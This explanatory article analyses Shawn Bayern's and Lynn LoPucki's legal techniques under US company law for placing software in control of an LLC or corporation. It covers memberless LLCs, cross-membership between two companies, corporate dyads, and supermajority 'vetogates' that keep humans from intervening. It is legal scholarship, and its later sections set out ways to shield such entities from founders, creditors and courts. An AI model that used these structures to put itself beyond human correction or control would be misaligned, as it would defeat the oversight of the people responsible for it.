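# Shawn Bayern's cross-membership technique for removing humans from the control of an LLC

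## How an LLC is controlled and why its members matter

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that existing US company statutes let a person put software in legal control of a limited liability company (LLC) and then leave the company. An LLC is a business that runs mostly on rules agreed among its owners, who are called members. A member may be a human being or another legal entity, and does not owe the company's debts merely by being a member. Bayern describes two routes. In the first, the person who sets up the company, whom he calls the founder, is its only member and leaves, so the company has no members. In the second, cross-membership, the founder sets up two companies, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Legal writers disagree about whether the law permits this. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that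 Bayern had shown how to confer legal personhood on an algorithm, and was alarmed by it. Matthew Scherer, in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article in the Nevada Law Journal, answered that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. Cross-membership is Bayern's reply to anyone who thinks that an LLC must always have a member.

### Members, managers and the operating agreement

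Every state has its own LLC statute, but many follow the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006 (RULLCA), with changes of their own. RULLCA comes from the Uniform Law Commission, a state-supported body of lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors that drafts model laws for states to adopt. The Commission last amended it in 2013. More than twenty states had based their LLC laws on it by the time of Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), a short summary of his argument for general readers.

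To form an LLC, someone files a brief certificate with the state, giving details such as the company's name, its address and the agent who will accept legal papers for it. The rules for running the company are in the operating agreement, a private contract that need not be filed and, under RULLCA, need not even be in writing. In *Statement of Patrick Guida and Thomas Hemmendinger*, testimony urging a Rhode Island senate committee to adopt the act, Guida and Hemmendinger (2026) explain that the operating agreement binds the company even if it has only one member, and even if it has taken no formal step to adopt the agreement. One person acting alone can therefore write all of a company's internal rules.

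If the operating agreement doesn't say how the company is managed, the company is member-managed, which means the members run it themselves, much as partners do. A majority of members decides ordinary business, but all of them must approve anything outside the ordinary course or any change to the agreement. The agreement can instead make the company manager-managed, so that the members own the business and managers run it. It can also set up a different structure. A corporate-style board is common, and Bayern suggests that an LLC could copy the United States government, with a two-chamber board, an executive and a separate group of adjudicators.

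An LLC's members and managers don't have to be human. Another company can fill either role, and lawyers have treated this as routine for decades. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) traces the practice to the use of corporations as general partners in limited partnerships, which combined the tax treatment of a partnership with the full limited liability of a corporation. By contrast, the Model Business Corporation Act, which plays a similar role for corporations to RULLCA's for LLCs, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Shareholders can agree to do without a board, but the act gives them no power to eliminate shareholders. These limits are a large part of why Bayern builds his technique on LLCs.

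Most of the provisions just described are default rules, which apply unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. Mandatory rules apply whatever the members have agreed. Under RULLCA, for instance, the members cannot eliminate their duty of good faith and fair dealing toward one another or the power of a court or the state to dissolve the company. The act collects its mandatory rules in one list (section 110(c) in the 2006 version, 105(c) after the later amendments), and Bayern takes any rule not on that list to be one the founder may change.

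### Leaving a company and ending one

A member who stops being a member has dissociated, and the company can continue without that member. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), the official text of RULLCA with comments, covers dissociation and the end of the company in separate articles.

An LLC ends in three stages: dissolution, winding up, and termination. Dissolution only starts the process. The operating agreement may specify events that cause it, a court may order it, and by default it also happens if the company goes long enough without members. During winding up, whoever is in charge collects what the company is owed and settles what it owes. The company still exists during this period and can sue and be sued. Bayern notes that winding up may last for years and that people who are not members may conduct it. The company's legal existence stops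 only at termination. Showing that a founder's departure dissolves an LLC therefore doesn't show that the LLC has ceased to exist, although a company that exists only to settle its affairs is much less than the founder wanted.

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal arrangements, including who its members are and what rights they have, wherever it does business. The Supreme Court described the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) as recognizing that only one state should have that authority. A company that operates in a second state ordinarily registers there, but registration does not change its membership or governance. A founder can therefore choose the state with the most permissive statute, and Bayern has maintained from the start that a single willing state would be enough. The doctrine does not exempt an LLC from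 the regulations or tort law of the places where it acts.

### Legal personhood in the thin sense

Bayern uses "personhood" as a contract or property lawyer would, to mean the ability to do basic legal things: make a contract, own property, sue, be sued, employ somebody or act as somebody's agent. He doesn't mean to raise larger questions about personhood for software. His more formal definition comes from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1917 sorted legal relations into types such as rights, duties and powers. Bayern counts anything to which the law can ascribe even one of these relations as a legal person, and different persons can hold different sets of them. In a 2021 interview, *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'*, he observed that corporations cannot marry and that two human beings cannot merge.

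This definition excludes constitutional rights and moral status. American courts have held that corporations have some rights of speech and religious exercise. Those decisions are bitterly contested, but an LLC can buy a building or sign a lease whether or not they stand. In *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern takes no position on what intelligence or consciousness is, or on what anyone might owe a machine that had either. His technique would work as well for a simple billing program as for a machine with a mind, and he considers this an advantage because the law need not wait for philosophers to settle those questions.

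Strictly speaking, the software does not become a legal person, even in the thin sense. Bayern concedes that a robot cannot hold title to a house. The LLC holds the title, and the robot, in his word, inhabits the LLC. LoPucki's phrase about conferring personhood on an algorithm is looser, and Bayern himself often prefers to call the arrangement a close surrogate for personhood. The difference matters in court, where the party to any lawsuit would be the LLC, an ordinary registered company.

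### Software output as an act of the company

Both routes rest on a premise about contracts. In an article first published in 2015, Bayern wrote, "Agreements are isomorphic with algorithms," meaning that the two have the same structure. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) named this idea the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle and stated it for companies. An operating agreement, or any similar private constitution of a legal entity, can adopt the state or actions of a physical system as the entity's acts.

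The argument starts from an ordinary contract, such as one in which a seller promises to deliver 500,000 items only if its own supply is adequate. Lawyers call that proviso a condition, and it works like an if-statement in a program. The law allows conditions of almost any complexity as long as they are verifiable, meaning roughly that a court could establish whether they have occurred. A contract may therefore refer to the result of a computation, and an operating agreement is a contract. If the agreement says that the company will enter into every transaction a certain program approves, the program's approval counts as the company's decision.

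Software already determines what one party owes another. A utility's program reads an electricity meter over a mobile signal and produces a bill that the customer has to pay. One of Bayern's colleagues did not know his own salary and was due a raise through a bulk computerized process. Quite possibly no human knew the new figure, but the university still owed it to him. These examples do not fully support Bayern's premise, because in each of them a utility or an employer controls the program and is free to replace it. Under the operating agreement Bayern proposes, software would make every decision for the company.

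In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), the legal scholar Lauren Scholz argued that an agreement that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. She did not direct this argument at Bayern's technique, but it is a possible objection to it. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements than the ones he has in mind, and that a founder can make the agreement as definite as necessary. His reply is convincing for a service with fixed prices and a short list of things it can do. It is less clearly convincing for an agreement to do whatever an open-ended system recommends, because a court might have trouble finding a standard for judging a breach.

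Bayern and colleagues' first example is an automated cloud-storage service. A customer pays through an automated interface, perhaps in cryptocurrency. The software uses the money to reserve space with a large provider such as Amazon or Oracle, then handles the customer's requests to retrieve files. No employee reviews any of this, and the terms offered to customers describe only what the algorithms can and cannot do.

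The LLC promises storage to the customer in one contract, and the provider promises storage to the LLC in another. The software is a party to neither. Under American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, which here is the LLC. If the files disappear, the customer has a claim against the LLC, and the LLC may have one against the provider. A company that fails to answer a complaint loses by default, so Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer at the outset, with authority only to defend the company.

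Now suppose the customer pays $10 a month and the space costs $8. The remaining $2 belongs to the LLC, and what happens to it depends on the members. If the founder is still the sole member, the founder can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time, take the accumulated money and switch to another program, so the software has only the authority the founder chooses to leave it. Bayern calls such an arrangement fragile, which is why the founder has to leave. But then the LLC has no members, and an LLC without members is by default headed for dissolution. The memberless route tries to change that default by agreement, while cross-membership tries to avoid leaving the LLC without members.

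### Where the idea came from

The idea of a company without owners predates the LLC's popularity. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), Meir Dan-Cohen asked readers to imagine the modern corporation as a machine with artificial intelligence that buys back all its outstanding shares, which leaves it "ownerless". He was testing theories about what organizations are and did not explain how to set up such a company legally.

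Bayern took up the thought experiment in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He noticed that Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account in any person's name, so a storage service or a network of vending machines could in practice trade for itself. To give the program a legal form for doing so, he proposed an LLC with no members. In the 2015 article, which a European journal reprinted the next year as *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), he dropped the reliance on Bitcoin and developed the general premise about agreements and algorithms. He also mentioned cross-membership there, but only as a "side note" in a footnote, for use under statutes that do not permit memberless companies.

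In 2017, Bayern and five co-authors examined whether German, Swiss and British company law allow similar arrangements. In his 2019 reply to Scherer's criticism, Bayern moved cross-membership from the footnotes to the main text and presented it as a practical way to avoid the dispute over companies without members. His 2021 book collects the earlier work and adds examples of who might want such a company, including a philanthropist who trusts an algorithm more than future employees to give money away, and a publisher that wants to assure its authors that an independent program will decide on licences for their work.

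## The sole member leaves: the steps and the dispute over what remains

In the memberless route, the founder forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that defers to the software, transfers the software to the company, and dissociates. Nobody seriously disputes that a founder can form the company and give it property. The operating agreement may be open to objection, but most of the argument is about what happens when the founder leaves.

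### Setting up the company

The founder begins by filing a certificate and becoming the only member of a member-managed LLC. The LLC is a separate legal person, but the founder controls it completely. Bayern points out that lawyers once thought even this was suspect. Warner Fuller wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1938 that the statutes of the day, fairly read, did not seem to contemplate a one-person corporation. Courts came to accept such companies anyway, and Bayern expects the memberless company to gain acceptance in the same way. The comparison is limited, since a one-person company still has an owner who can make decisions for it.

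Next, the founder adopts the operating agreement, which makes the software's output the company's decision. Scholz's objection about indefiniteness would apply here. Bayern answers that the founder can add detail, and the objection also seems weaker against an operating agreement than against an ordinary contract. Indefiniteness matters most when one party sues another for breach and the court cannot tell what they promised, but once the founder has left, no member remains to sue. A dispute with an outsider over whether the company agreed to a deal is more likely, and a court could settle it by finding out what the program did. The agreement would still need to specify which copy of the program counts and what happens if it fails.

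New York's Appellate Division has twice held that an operating agreement does not bind an LLC that hasn't signed it, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *NY LLCs Not Automatically Bound to Operating Agreement* (2025). In one of those cases, *Wythe Berry v. Goldman*, the court distinguished New York's statute from RULLCA on this point, as Smith, Miller and Pfingsten explain in *Drawing the Line*. If only the founder has signed, the agreement binds nobody still connected with the company once the founder leaves. The founder can avoid this by signing twice, once personally and once for the LLC. Bayern and colleagues had already listed the LLC as a possible party. Under the definitions in the Delaware Code, an agreement with only one party is enforceable and can give rights to people who are not parties to it.

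The founder then transfers the equipment that runs the software, and any intellectual property in the software, to the LLC. Until then, the founder could shut the program down as its owner, whatever the operating agreement provided. Afterwards, the company owns the program that makes its decisions. This is strange but not legally difficult because, as LoPucki notes, the law treats an algorithm as property. But if the company only licenses the software from someone else, the licensor may still be able to withdraw the licence.

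Finally, the founder dissociates, or stops being a member, and gives up the right to manage the company. Under RULLCA, a departing member by default keeps any right to receive distributions, which are payments out of the company's funds. A founder who keeps this right becomes what the act calls a transferee, someone who has a right to distributions but is not a member.

### The uniform act: 90 days by default

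In the 2006 version of RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members." Bayern illustrates the ordinary use of this clause with a family LLC whose operating agreement makes the surviving parent the sole member. When that parent dies, any child who meets a certain criterion has thirty days to choose to become a managing member. The company may have no members during that time, and nobody would want it to dissolve for that reason.

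Bayern's technique depends on making the 90-day period unlimited. He argues that the founder can do this because the act's list of mandatory rules omits the 90-day clause, though it includes other causes of dissolution, such as a court order that a member obtains because of fraud or oppression. In 2014 he allowed that the omission might be "an oversight." That is unlikely because, as Bayern later pointed out, the drafters' comment on the 2013 version describes every cause of dissolution in the section as a default rule except dissolution by a court or by the state.

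According to Bayern, Scherer answers that an operating agreement cannot govern when an LLC must dissolve, because RULLCA does not expressly authorize it to. Bayern replies that the agreement may govern the company's activities and how it conducts them. Whether dissolution is an "activity" is debatable, but RULLCA's list of mandatory rules gives him a better argument. The list forbids changes to some causes of dissolution, and the drafters would have had no reason to include that restriction if an agreement could not change any of them.

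The 2013 amendments also let transferees prevent the company's dissolution if, before the 90 days end, those with a majority of the rights to distributions consent to admit a new member and that person joins. A founder who resigns but keeps those rights is the only transferee, so he can choose the new member. The clause does not prevent him from choosing himself. He would then be the sole member again, with the usual power to rewrite the operating agreement and replace the software.

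A founder who wants to leave for good must therefore do more than resign. If the founder gave the economic rights to a charity, for example, the power to appoint a new member would pass to the charity. The operating agreement would also have to remove that power, or at least limit what a new member could do. As Bayern notes in discussing single-member companies, RULLCA allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval for any amendment, or to make amendments depend on a condition.

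The rescue clause suggests that the drafters saw the memberless period as time to find a successor. That supports the argument LoPucki attributes to Scherer's blog posts, that memberless LLCs can exist only briefly under the uniform act. But an operating agreement can override a default rule even when the drafters had a good reason for it. Bayern has the stronger argument under RULLCA, provided that the operating agreement expressly displaces the 90-day rule. If the agreement doesn't address the rule, the company dissolves under it.

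Because states alter the model act when they adopt it, a founder would have to check the local version. In Minnesota, for example, the 90 days can begin only after the company has admitted its first member. This exempts a company that has never had a member, but not one whose founder joins and then leaves.

### New York and Delaware: time to find a successor

By contrast, a New York LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members," according to the New York State Senate's *Section 701 Dissolution* (2014), unless the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and to the admission of a new member. The new member may be the representative or an assignee. The representative has 180 days to agree, "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement." The wording was the same in July 2026, when Public.Law last verified its page *N.Y. Limited Liability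 Company Law Section 701*.

Bayern and colleagues read this as allowing an LLC to remain without members for as long as the agreement provides. They quote the words about the period but omit the condition attached to it. The full clause lets the agreement change how long the representative has to act. If the agreement allows a hundred years, the representative has that long, but the company still survives only if the representative consents and a new member joins.

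The clause also backdates the new member's admission to the moment the last member left, so a rescued company legally has no gap in its membership. This weakens a reply Bayern made to Scherer in 2019. Bayern argued that New York's legislature could have stopped after providing that a company without members dissolves, and that by adding further text it provided for companies that have no members and do not dissolve. But the added text provides a way to supply the missing member.

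A founder might still try to exploit a very long period, such as a hundred years. Until it ended, nobody could be sure that the rescue had failed. A court might treat the company as still in business until the deadline, or as dissolved unless the representative acts. Either way, a bank or a buyer would have good reason to hesitate to deal with it.

Bayern could also rely on the phrase "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement," which comes just before the rescue provision. On a generous reading, an agreement could replace the requirement of a new member with another condition or drop it entirely. The phrase more naturally applies only to the rescue, so that an agreement can change or remove the rescue but not the rule that a company without members dissolves. The statute, as quoted in the New York Courts' *Matter of Spires v Lighthouse Solutions, LLC*, allows a New York operating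 agreement to contain only provisions "not inconsistent with law." In practice, "legal representative" also suggests an executor or a guardian, and a healthy founder who resigns may not have one.

Scherer therefore has the stronger argument in New York. LoPucki calls the memberless reading "questionable" under both New York law and RULLCA, but he cites Scherer's posts and doesn't analyze the statutes himself. His doubt is better founded for New York than for RULLCA.

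Delaware's rule resembles New York's. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC with no members dissolves unless it gets a new one. The last member's personal representative can agree, within 90 days or another agreed period, to continue the company and to admit a new member, who can be the representative or, in the text published by FindLaw, a "nominee or designee." An operating agreement can also arrange in advance for someone to join after the last member has left.

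The layout of the Delaware section also counts against Bayern. The paragraph on dissolution by a vote of the members begins with the words "Unless otherwise provided in a limited liability company agreement." The paragraph on companies without members uses that phrase only inside the exception for the personal representative. Bayern could cite Delaware's declared policy of giving maximum effect to freedom of contract. That policy would help him with an ambiguous clause, but the general rule on memberless companies is fairly clear.

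Delaware has at times allowed a long time to rescue a company. Under the version in Justia's *2014 Delaware Code* (2014), the last member's representative could continue the company even after an event that would dissolve it, as long as nobody had yet filed a certificate of cancellation. But the statute still required someone to decide to continue the company.

### Virginia and the shelf company

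Bayern also points out that LLCs without members already exist. Lawyers sometimes form companies in advance, known as shelf LLCs, and keep them unused until a client needs one. Virginia's statute refers to an LLC with "no members as of the commencement of its existence" and, according to Bayern, sets no default deadline for appointing a new member after the last one leaves.

Virginia law suits Bayern's technique because, on his account, it sets no deadline for appointing a member, so a founder has none to remove. The provision he cites also shows that an LLC there need not have a member at every moment, which gives him the better argument that a memberless LLC can exist in Virginia. Whether one can last indefinitely is less certain, because the provision concerns how people become members, and the lack of a deadline for appointing someone does not quite amount to permission never to do so.

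Bayern's other examples are weaker. He relies on a provision in the 2006 version of RULLCA for a company that "will have no members" when the state files its certificate. Carter Bishop, one of the act's two reporters, wrote that shelf LLCs had caused considerable debate during the drafting. The resulting permission was narrow, since the certificate lapsed unless an organizer notified the state within 90 days that the company had at least one member. The 2013 amendments removed even this permission, and under the amended text a company does not form until at least one person has become a member. North Carolina dropped a requirement that an LLC have at least one initial member. Its statute now mentions the possibility that the articles do not identify the initial members, but a company can have members whom its articles do not name.

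Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from one run by software, but he objects that most of Scherer's argument would rule out both. Other writers have also accepted that memberless companies are possible in some states. Gervais and Nay, writing in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, gave the example of an LLC whose partners have all died. Such a company has lost its members by accident, but heirs or executors will usually be looking for someone to take over.

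### Scherer's arguments from definitions

Scherer also argues from the statutes' definitions that an LLC "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless" (*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Nevada Law Journal, 2018, as quoted by Bayern, who dates it to 2019). New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons." On Scherer's reading, a company with no members falls outside that definition, whatever its operating agreement provides.

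Bayern replies that definitions explain terms and do not lay down rules. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires." Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters not to put substantive provisions in definitions, and Bayern cites court decisions that draw the same distinction.

He also points to an earlier debate about partnerships. The Revised Uniform Partnership Act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and the law professor Robert Hillman argued that a partnership must therefore dissolve when only one partner is left. Donald Weidner, who had been the act's reporter, answered that Hillman was reading too much into the definition. The act already had three articles on what happens when partners leave.

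Weidner's answer is persuasive, and it defeats Scherer's argument in the many states whose statutes do not define an LLC as having members. It helps Bayern less in New York because, if the dissolution provisions control, a court has to apply the clause that dissolves an LLC without members unless a representative acts to continue it. Scherer's position could therefore still prevail there even if the argument about the definition fails.

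His other textual argument is against Scherer's claim that statutes based on RULLCA, including those of Florida, Washington and Wyoming, require either members or managers to run an LLC. Bayern points out that these statutes define a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one category or the other, even if it has no members.

This answers the point about wording but doesn't explain who or what can act for a member-managed company with no members. Bayern's answer has to be that the operating agreement makes the software's output the company's act, which depends on his premise about agreements and algorithms. If a court rejected that premise, the company would have nobody to run it.

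Scherer once argued that LLC managers in New York must be human because the statute refers to a manager as "him or her." Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies there for decades, and that statutes elsewhere use the same pronouns for corporations. In a later article, Scherer claims only that the pronouns show what the legislature had in mind.

### If the company does dissolve

A dissolved company still exists during winding up, and Bayern faults Scherer for overlooking this. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision that called a corporation's dissolution its "utter extinction." Bayern notes that the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year and held that the company still existed to the extent needed to defend its right to exist. Modern LLC statutes are clearer. Under the Delaware Code, for example, an LLC remains a separate legal entity until cancellation.

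Bayern is right about this, and he adds that an algorithm could control the winding up. The New York State Senate's *Section 703 Winding up* partly supports him, because an operating agreement can override the default rule that the members wind up the company. But a court may take over for good cause if a member, a member's legal representative or an assignee applies, and it may appoint a receiver. Anyone to whom the founder has assigned an interest in the company could therefore ask a court to remove the software from control.

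In that time, the automated storage company could return its customers' files, collect unpaid bills and settle with Amazon or Oracle, but it could not keep signing up new customers. To run an ongoing business in New York or Delaware, the company needs a member, and cross-membership is Bayern's way of giving it one that is not human.

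## Two companies as each other's members

Cross-membership relies on the rule that one LLC can be a member of another. Bayern first set out the technique in 2015, in footnote 43 of *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. A person forms two member-managed LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put an autonomous system in control. The person then has each company admit the other as a member and withdraws from both. This leaves, in Bayern's words, "simply two entities with one member each."

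In his 2019 reply to Scherer, Bayern made adopting the operating agreements a separate step and called the person the founder. He also no longer required the two agreements to be identical. A could therefore run the cloud-storage business while B did little except serve as A's member.

| Step (2019 version) | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|
| The founder forms A and B | Founder | Founder |
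| Each company adopts its operating agreement | Founder | Founder |
| A admits B, and B admits A | Founder and B | Founder and A |
| The founder leaves both companies | B | A |

The founder can leave either company first, as long as each has already admitted the other. If he leaves A first, A still has B as a member, and B has both the founder and A. Each company always has at least one member, so the uniform act's 90-day period never begins and the New York and Delaware rules on memberless companies don't apply. The arrangement also answers Scherer's argument from New York's definition of an LLC as an organization of one or more persons, because companies have been members of New York LLCs for decades. Bayern reads Scherer as accepting that such a workaround would succeed in practice, and quotes him as seeing no "provisions that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup."

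Neither version of the steps includes transferring the software, although the memberless route does. The founder would still need to transfer it and choose which company gets it. If A owns the software and B only uses it, a creditor who seizes A's property could disable both companies.

Under RULLCA's default rule, which Bayern quotes in the 2015 article, an LLC pays distributions in equal shares to its members and former members, so the founder is still entitled to a share after leaving. Suppose A distributes the $2 it earns from a storage customer. The founder, as a former member, gets $1 and B gets $1. If B then distributes its dollar, the founder gets 50 cents and A gets 50 cents. If the companies keep passing on what they receive, the founder eventually collects the whole $2. An operating agreement can override the rule, and a founder who wants the software to keep its earnings would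 have to make sure it does.

### LoPucki's analysis of the pair

LoPucki doubts that an LLC can exist without members, but he accepts cross-membership. He reads American LLC statutes as expecting a company to have at least one member. The uniform act and the Delaware statute both define a member as a person, and define "person" to include artificial entities, so two LLCs that are each other's only members meet the requirement. He concludes that the technique probably works in all or nearly all US jurisdictions. He calls the two companies a "dyad" and treats them as algorithmic entities, his term for legal entities whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation.

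LoPucki relies less on definitions than Scherer does, since he uses them only to determine who can be a member. His conclusion about the whole country is less secure because he cites only two statutes for it, and a state could have an unusual definition or restriction. But a founder needs only one state that allows the arrangement, or two if he forms the companies in different states.

### Corporations

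Bayern originally thought the technique would not extend to corporations. In 2015 he wrote that the requirement of human directors made it "impossible to create an autonomous corporation," and he added in a footnote on cross-membership that corporate statutes often stop companies from voting shares they hold in each other. LoPucki disagrees with him about directors and thinks a founder can get around the voting rules.

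Delaware requires a corporation to have a board unless its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose 2016 certificate provides that BA 230 LLC manages it in place of a board. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki concludes from this result, the wording of the statute and the opinions of other scholars that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation.

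The statute's wording is better evidence than the charter, because a filing office's acceptance of a certificate is not a court ruling that the arrangement is valid, and the clause LoPucki quotes names an LLC as manager, not an algorithm. Still, Bayern moved toward LoPucki's position in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021), where he accepted that a corporation's organizers may eliminate its board and that an agreement alone can direct a modern corporation.

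LoPucki's corporate dyad consists of Parent Corporation and Subsidiary Corporation. Neither has a board, and each one's certificate names the other as its manager. Subsidiary issues all its shares to Parent, Parent issues no shares, and the same algorithm runs both. Unlike Bayern's pair of LLCs, the two corporations manage each other without owning each other. Nobody owns Parent, which makes it a corporate counterpart of the memberless LLC. LoPucki thinks Delaware permits a corporation to issue no shares because the corporation statute provides only that a corporation "may" issue stock, and elsewhere refers to corporations that have begun business without issuing any.

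Delaware calls for an annual shareholders' meeting to elect directors. Parent has no shareholders or directors, but under the statute a missed meeting does not invalidate a corporation's acts or dissolve it. A more serious risk is that Parent's founder, or the founder's creditors, might demand shares and remove the algorithm, because a few courts have treated the people who set up a corporation as its owners even though it never issued them stock. LoPucki proposes having another company set up Parent. That company then renounces any ownership, transfers its remaining rights and dissolves, so nobody has a claim to the shares.

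Parent also cannot do anything that needs its shareholders' approval, such as merging with another company. LoPucki doesn't think this matters, since Parent exists only to manage Subsidiary and vote Subsidiary's shares. Subsidiary does the business, and Parent, as its shareholder, can approve a merger or the sale of Subsidiary's assets. A buyer's lawyers would want proof of that approval. LoPucki suggests giving them Subsidiary's certificate and two written consents from Parent, one as manager and one as shareholder.

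### The rule against circular voting

Section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation statute prevents a corporation from voting its own shares, including through another corporation in which it holds a majority of the voting shares. Without the rule, a board could keep itself in office by having a subsidiary buy the parent's stock and telling the subsidiary how to vote. The Model Business Corporation Act has a similar restriction, with an exception for "special circumstances."

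LoPucki gives two reasons why section 160(c) would not stop his corporate dyad. First, a Delaware court held in 2001, in the *Best Lock* litigation, that the section bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares but lets the parent vote the subsidiary's, and in the dyad only Parent holds shares. Second, Parent controls Subsidiary through the power to manage it, so it does not need to vote. Delaware courts generally judge a step that complies with one section of the corporation statute by that section alone, even if another section would have blocked a different way of reaching the same result.

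The first reason is enough for the structure LoPucki describes, since only one corporation owns shares in the other. A founder who wanted the two corporations to own each other would need more, and LoPucki suggests forming Parent abroad. In *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the law of Panama to a Panamanian parent and allowed its Delaware subsidiary to vote the parent's shares. The court allowed this only "under limited circumstances," and the case did not involve a company controlled by an algorithm. The decision supports LoPucki on the choice of law but doesn't settle whether a court would accept the rest of the scheme.

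LLC statutes typically have no rule like section 160(c). Bayern says this is because the corporate rule concerns public-company boards trying to fend off takeovers, while LLCs matter mostly outside the public markets. A court could in theory apply the rule to LLCs by analogy, because cross-membership does cement control of a company. But the rule protects other shareholders from a board they cannot remove, and Bayern's two LLCs have no other members to protect.

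### Model Act corporations and partnerships

LoPucki points out that under the Model Business Corporation Act, a sole shareholder that takes over from the board can be a company, so an algorithm could control both the shareholder and the corporation. But someone must still own the shareholder, unless the law allows it to exist without an owner. The founder would therefore need a pair of LLCs, or something like Parent, at the top of the structure.

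Partnerships work in much the same way. A limited partnership needs a general partner and a limited partner, and either may be a company. Two companies can also form a general partnership and agree that an algorithm will make all its decisions. LoPucki advises keeping the partners in existence, because the partnership may need them to act. As with a Model Act corporation, the founder still has to arrange who owns the companies above the partnership.

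### Who acts for each company

Because both LLCs are member-managed, A runs B and B runs A once the founder leaves. If B needs a decision from its member, A has to make it, but A depends on its own member, which is B. Under the default rules alone, each company has a member, but neither has anyone who can make decisions.

Bayern's operating agreements make software the decision-maker by treating its output as the company's act. Each agreement should cover the decisions its company makes as the other's member, as well as that company's own business. If A's agreement dealt only with storage contracts, a court might be unsure whether A had validly voted on anything in B.

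Cross-membership therefore answers only part of the objection to memberless companies, the claim that an LLC must have a member. It still depends on Bayern's premise about agreements and algorithms, because without that premise each company would have a member that could not act. A human agent could sign documents for A, but somebody or something would have to give that agent authority and instructions.

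Bayern observes that the arrangement can work without either company voting as a member of the other, because the operating agreements can direct everything. The storage company could take orders, buy space and pay its bills for years without asking its member for anything. By default, though, it would need its member's approval to merge, or to change its operating agreement if the software became obsolete.

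Voting also lets the software change the rules that bind it, a power it would not have in a memberless LLC. By default, an LLC's only member can rewrite its operating agreement, so software that controls both companies could have A amend B's agreement and B amend A's. This might be useful if a supplier closed down or the law changed. But a philanthropist who wanted the company to follow fixed instructions would have to restrict amendments before leaving.

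### If one company fails

The two companies also depend on each other to survive. If nobody pays A's annual fees and the state dissolves it, A still exists during winding up, but that does not determine whether it is still B's member.

Under RULLCA, a person who joins an LLC remains a member until one of the act's listed causes of dissociation occurs. B is itself a company, so how long it remains a member depends on whether its membership ends when it dissolves or only when it terminates. An operating agreement may add other causes, so the founder would have to check both the agreement and the state's version of the act.

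If A's dissolution is enough to end its membership in B, B loses its only member at once, and the rules on memberless companies apply after all. If A has to terminate first, B has a member until A's winding up ends. But A still has to dispose of its property, including its interest in B. Anything left after A has paid its creditors would ordinarily go to A's member, B, which would receive the economic rights in itself and still have no one to replace A as its member.

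The failure could also spread. If B lost its member and then dissolved, A might lose its own member, and paying A's overdue fees might no longer be enough to repair the pair. The Uniform Law Commission's act has a section on reinstating an LLC that the state has dissolved, so the software would do best to pay the fees and apply for reinstatement quickly, while B is intact. The same program may be responsible for both companies' fees, so a single fault could cause both to be dissolved.

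A's creditors are another danger. A's interest in B is property, and a creditor with an unpaid judgment against A may try to seize it. If the law governing B lets a creditor take over a sole member's entire interest, including the right to manage, the creditor could become B's only member, rewrite the operating agreement and replace the software. The founder could reduce this risk by running the business through B, so that B takes on most of the debts and A is less likely to have creditors.

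More companies would make the arrangement sturdier. Bayern refers to "groups of LLCs" that own one another, so the technique isn't limited to two. If A, B and C are all members of one another and the state dissolves A, B and C are still each other's members. The software could also add C later, since an LLC can form another LLC and A and B can vote to admit it. LoPucki makes a related point about copies of an algorithmic entity in three jurisdictions, where a court order against one would not affect the others. But his copies are independent, whereas companies that own one another have claims on each other and may share the same software.

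Bayern also suggests forming A and B in different states, which could make it harder for an opponent to get documents or bring both companies before one court. This arrangement would only partly protect the pair against a hostile change in one state's law, because losing either company would leave the other without a member. The founder would also have to satisfy both states' statutes.

### Human members who cannot practically act

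Bayern's fallback is to keep human members but make it nearly impossible for them to interfere. He borrows the term "vetogates" from political economy, where it means the points at which opponents can block a bill. An operating agreement can create similar obstacles. Many small companies already require a supermajority to change anything, and some end up unable to act because their members cannot agree.

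In Bayern's example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random from widely scattered places, who each receive a small payment for joining. Any new business decision or amendment to the operating agreement requires 990 of them to take part and agree. The founder also pays 20 members to promise to vote no on everything. If they keep their promise, no proposal can get more than 980 votes, so at least ten of them would have to break it for a proposal to pass.

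Older corporate law made this sort of arrangement difficult because courts scrutinized voting agreements and corporations had to hold annual meetings. LLC statutes usually don't require meetings, and modern law allows voting agreements even in corporations. Bayern adds that a founder would rarely need a thousand strangers, because four supporters of the project could remain as members, require unanimous consent to interfere with the software, and sign private contracts promising not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company.

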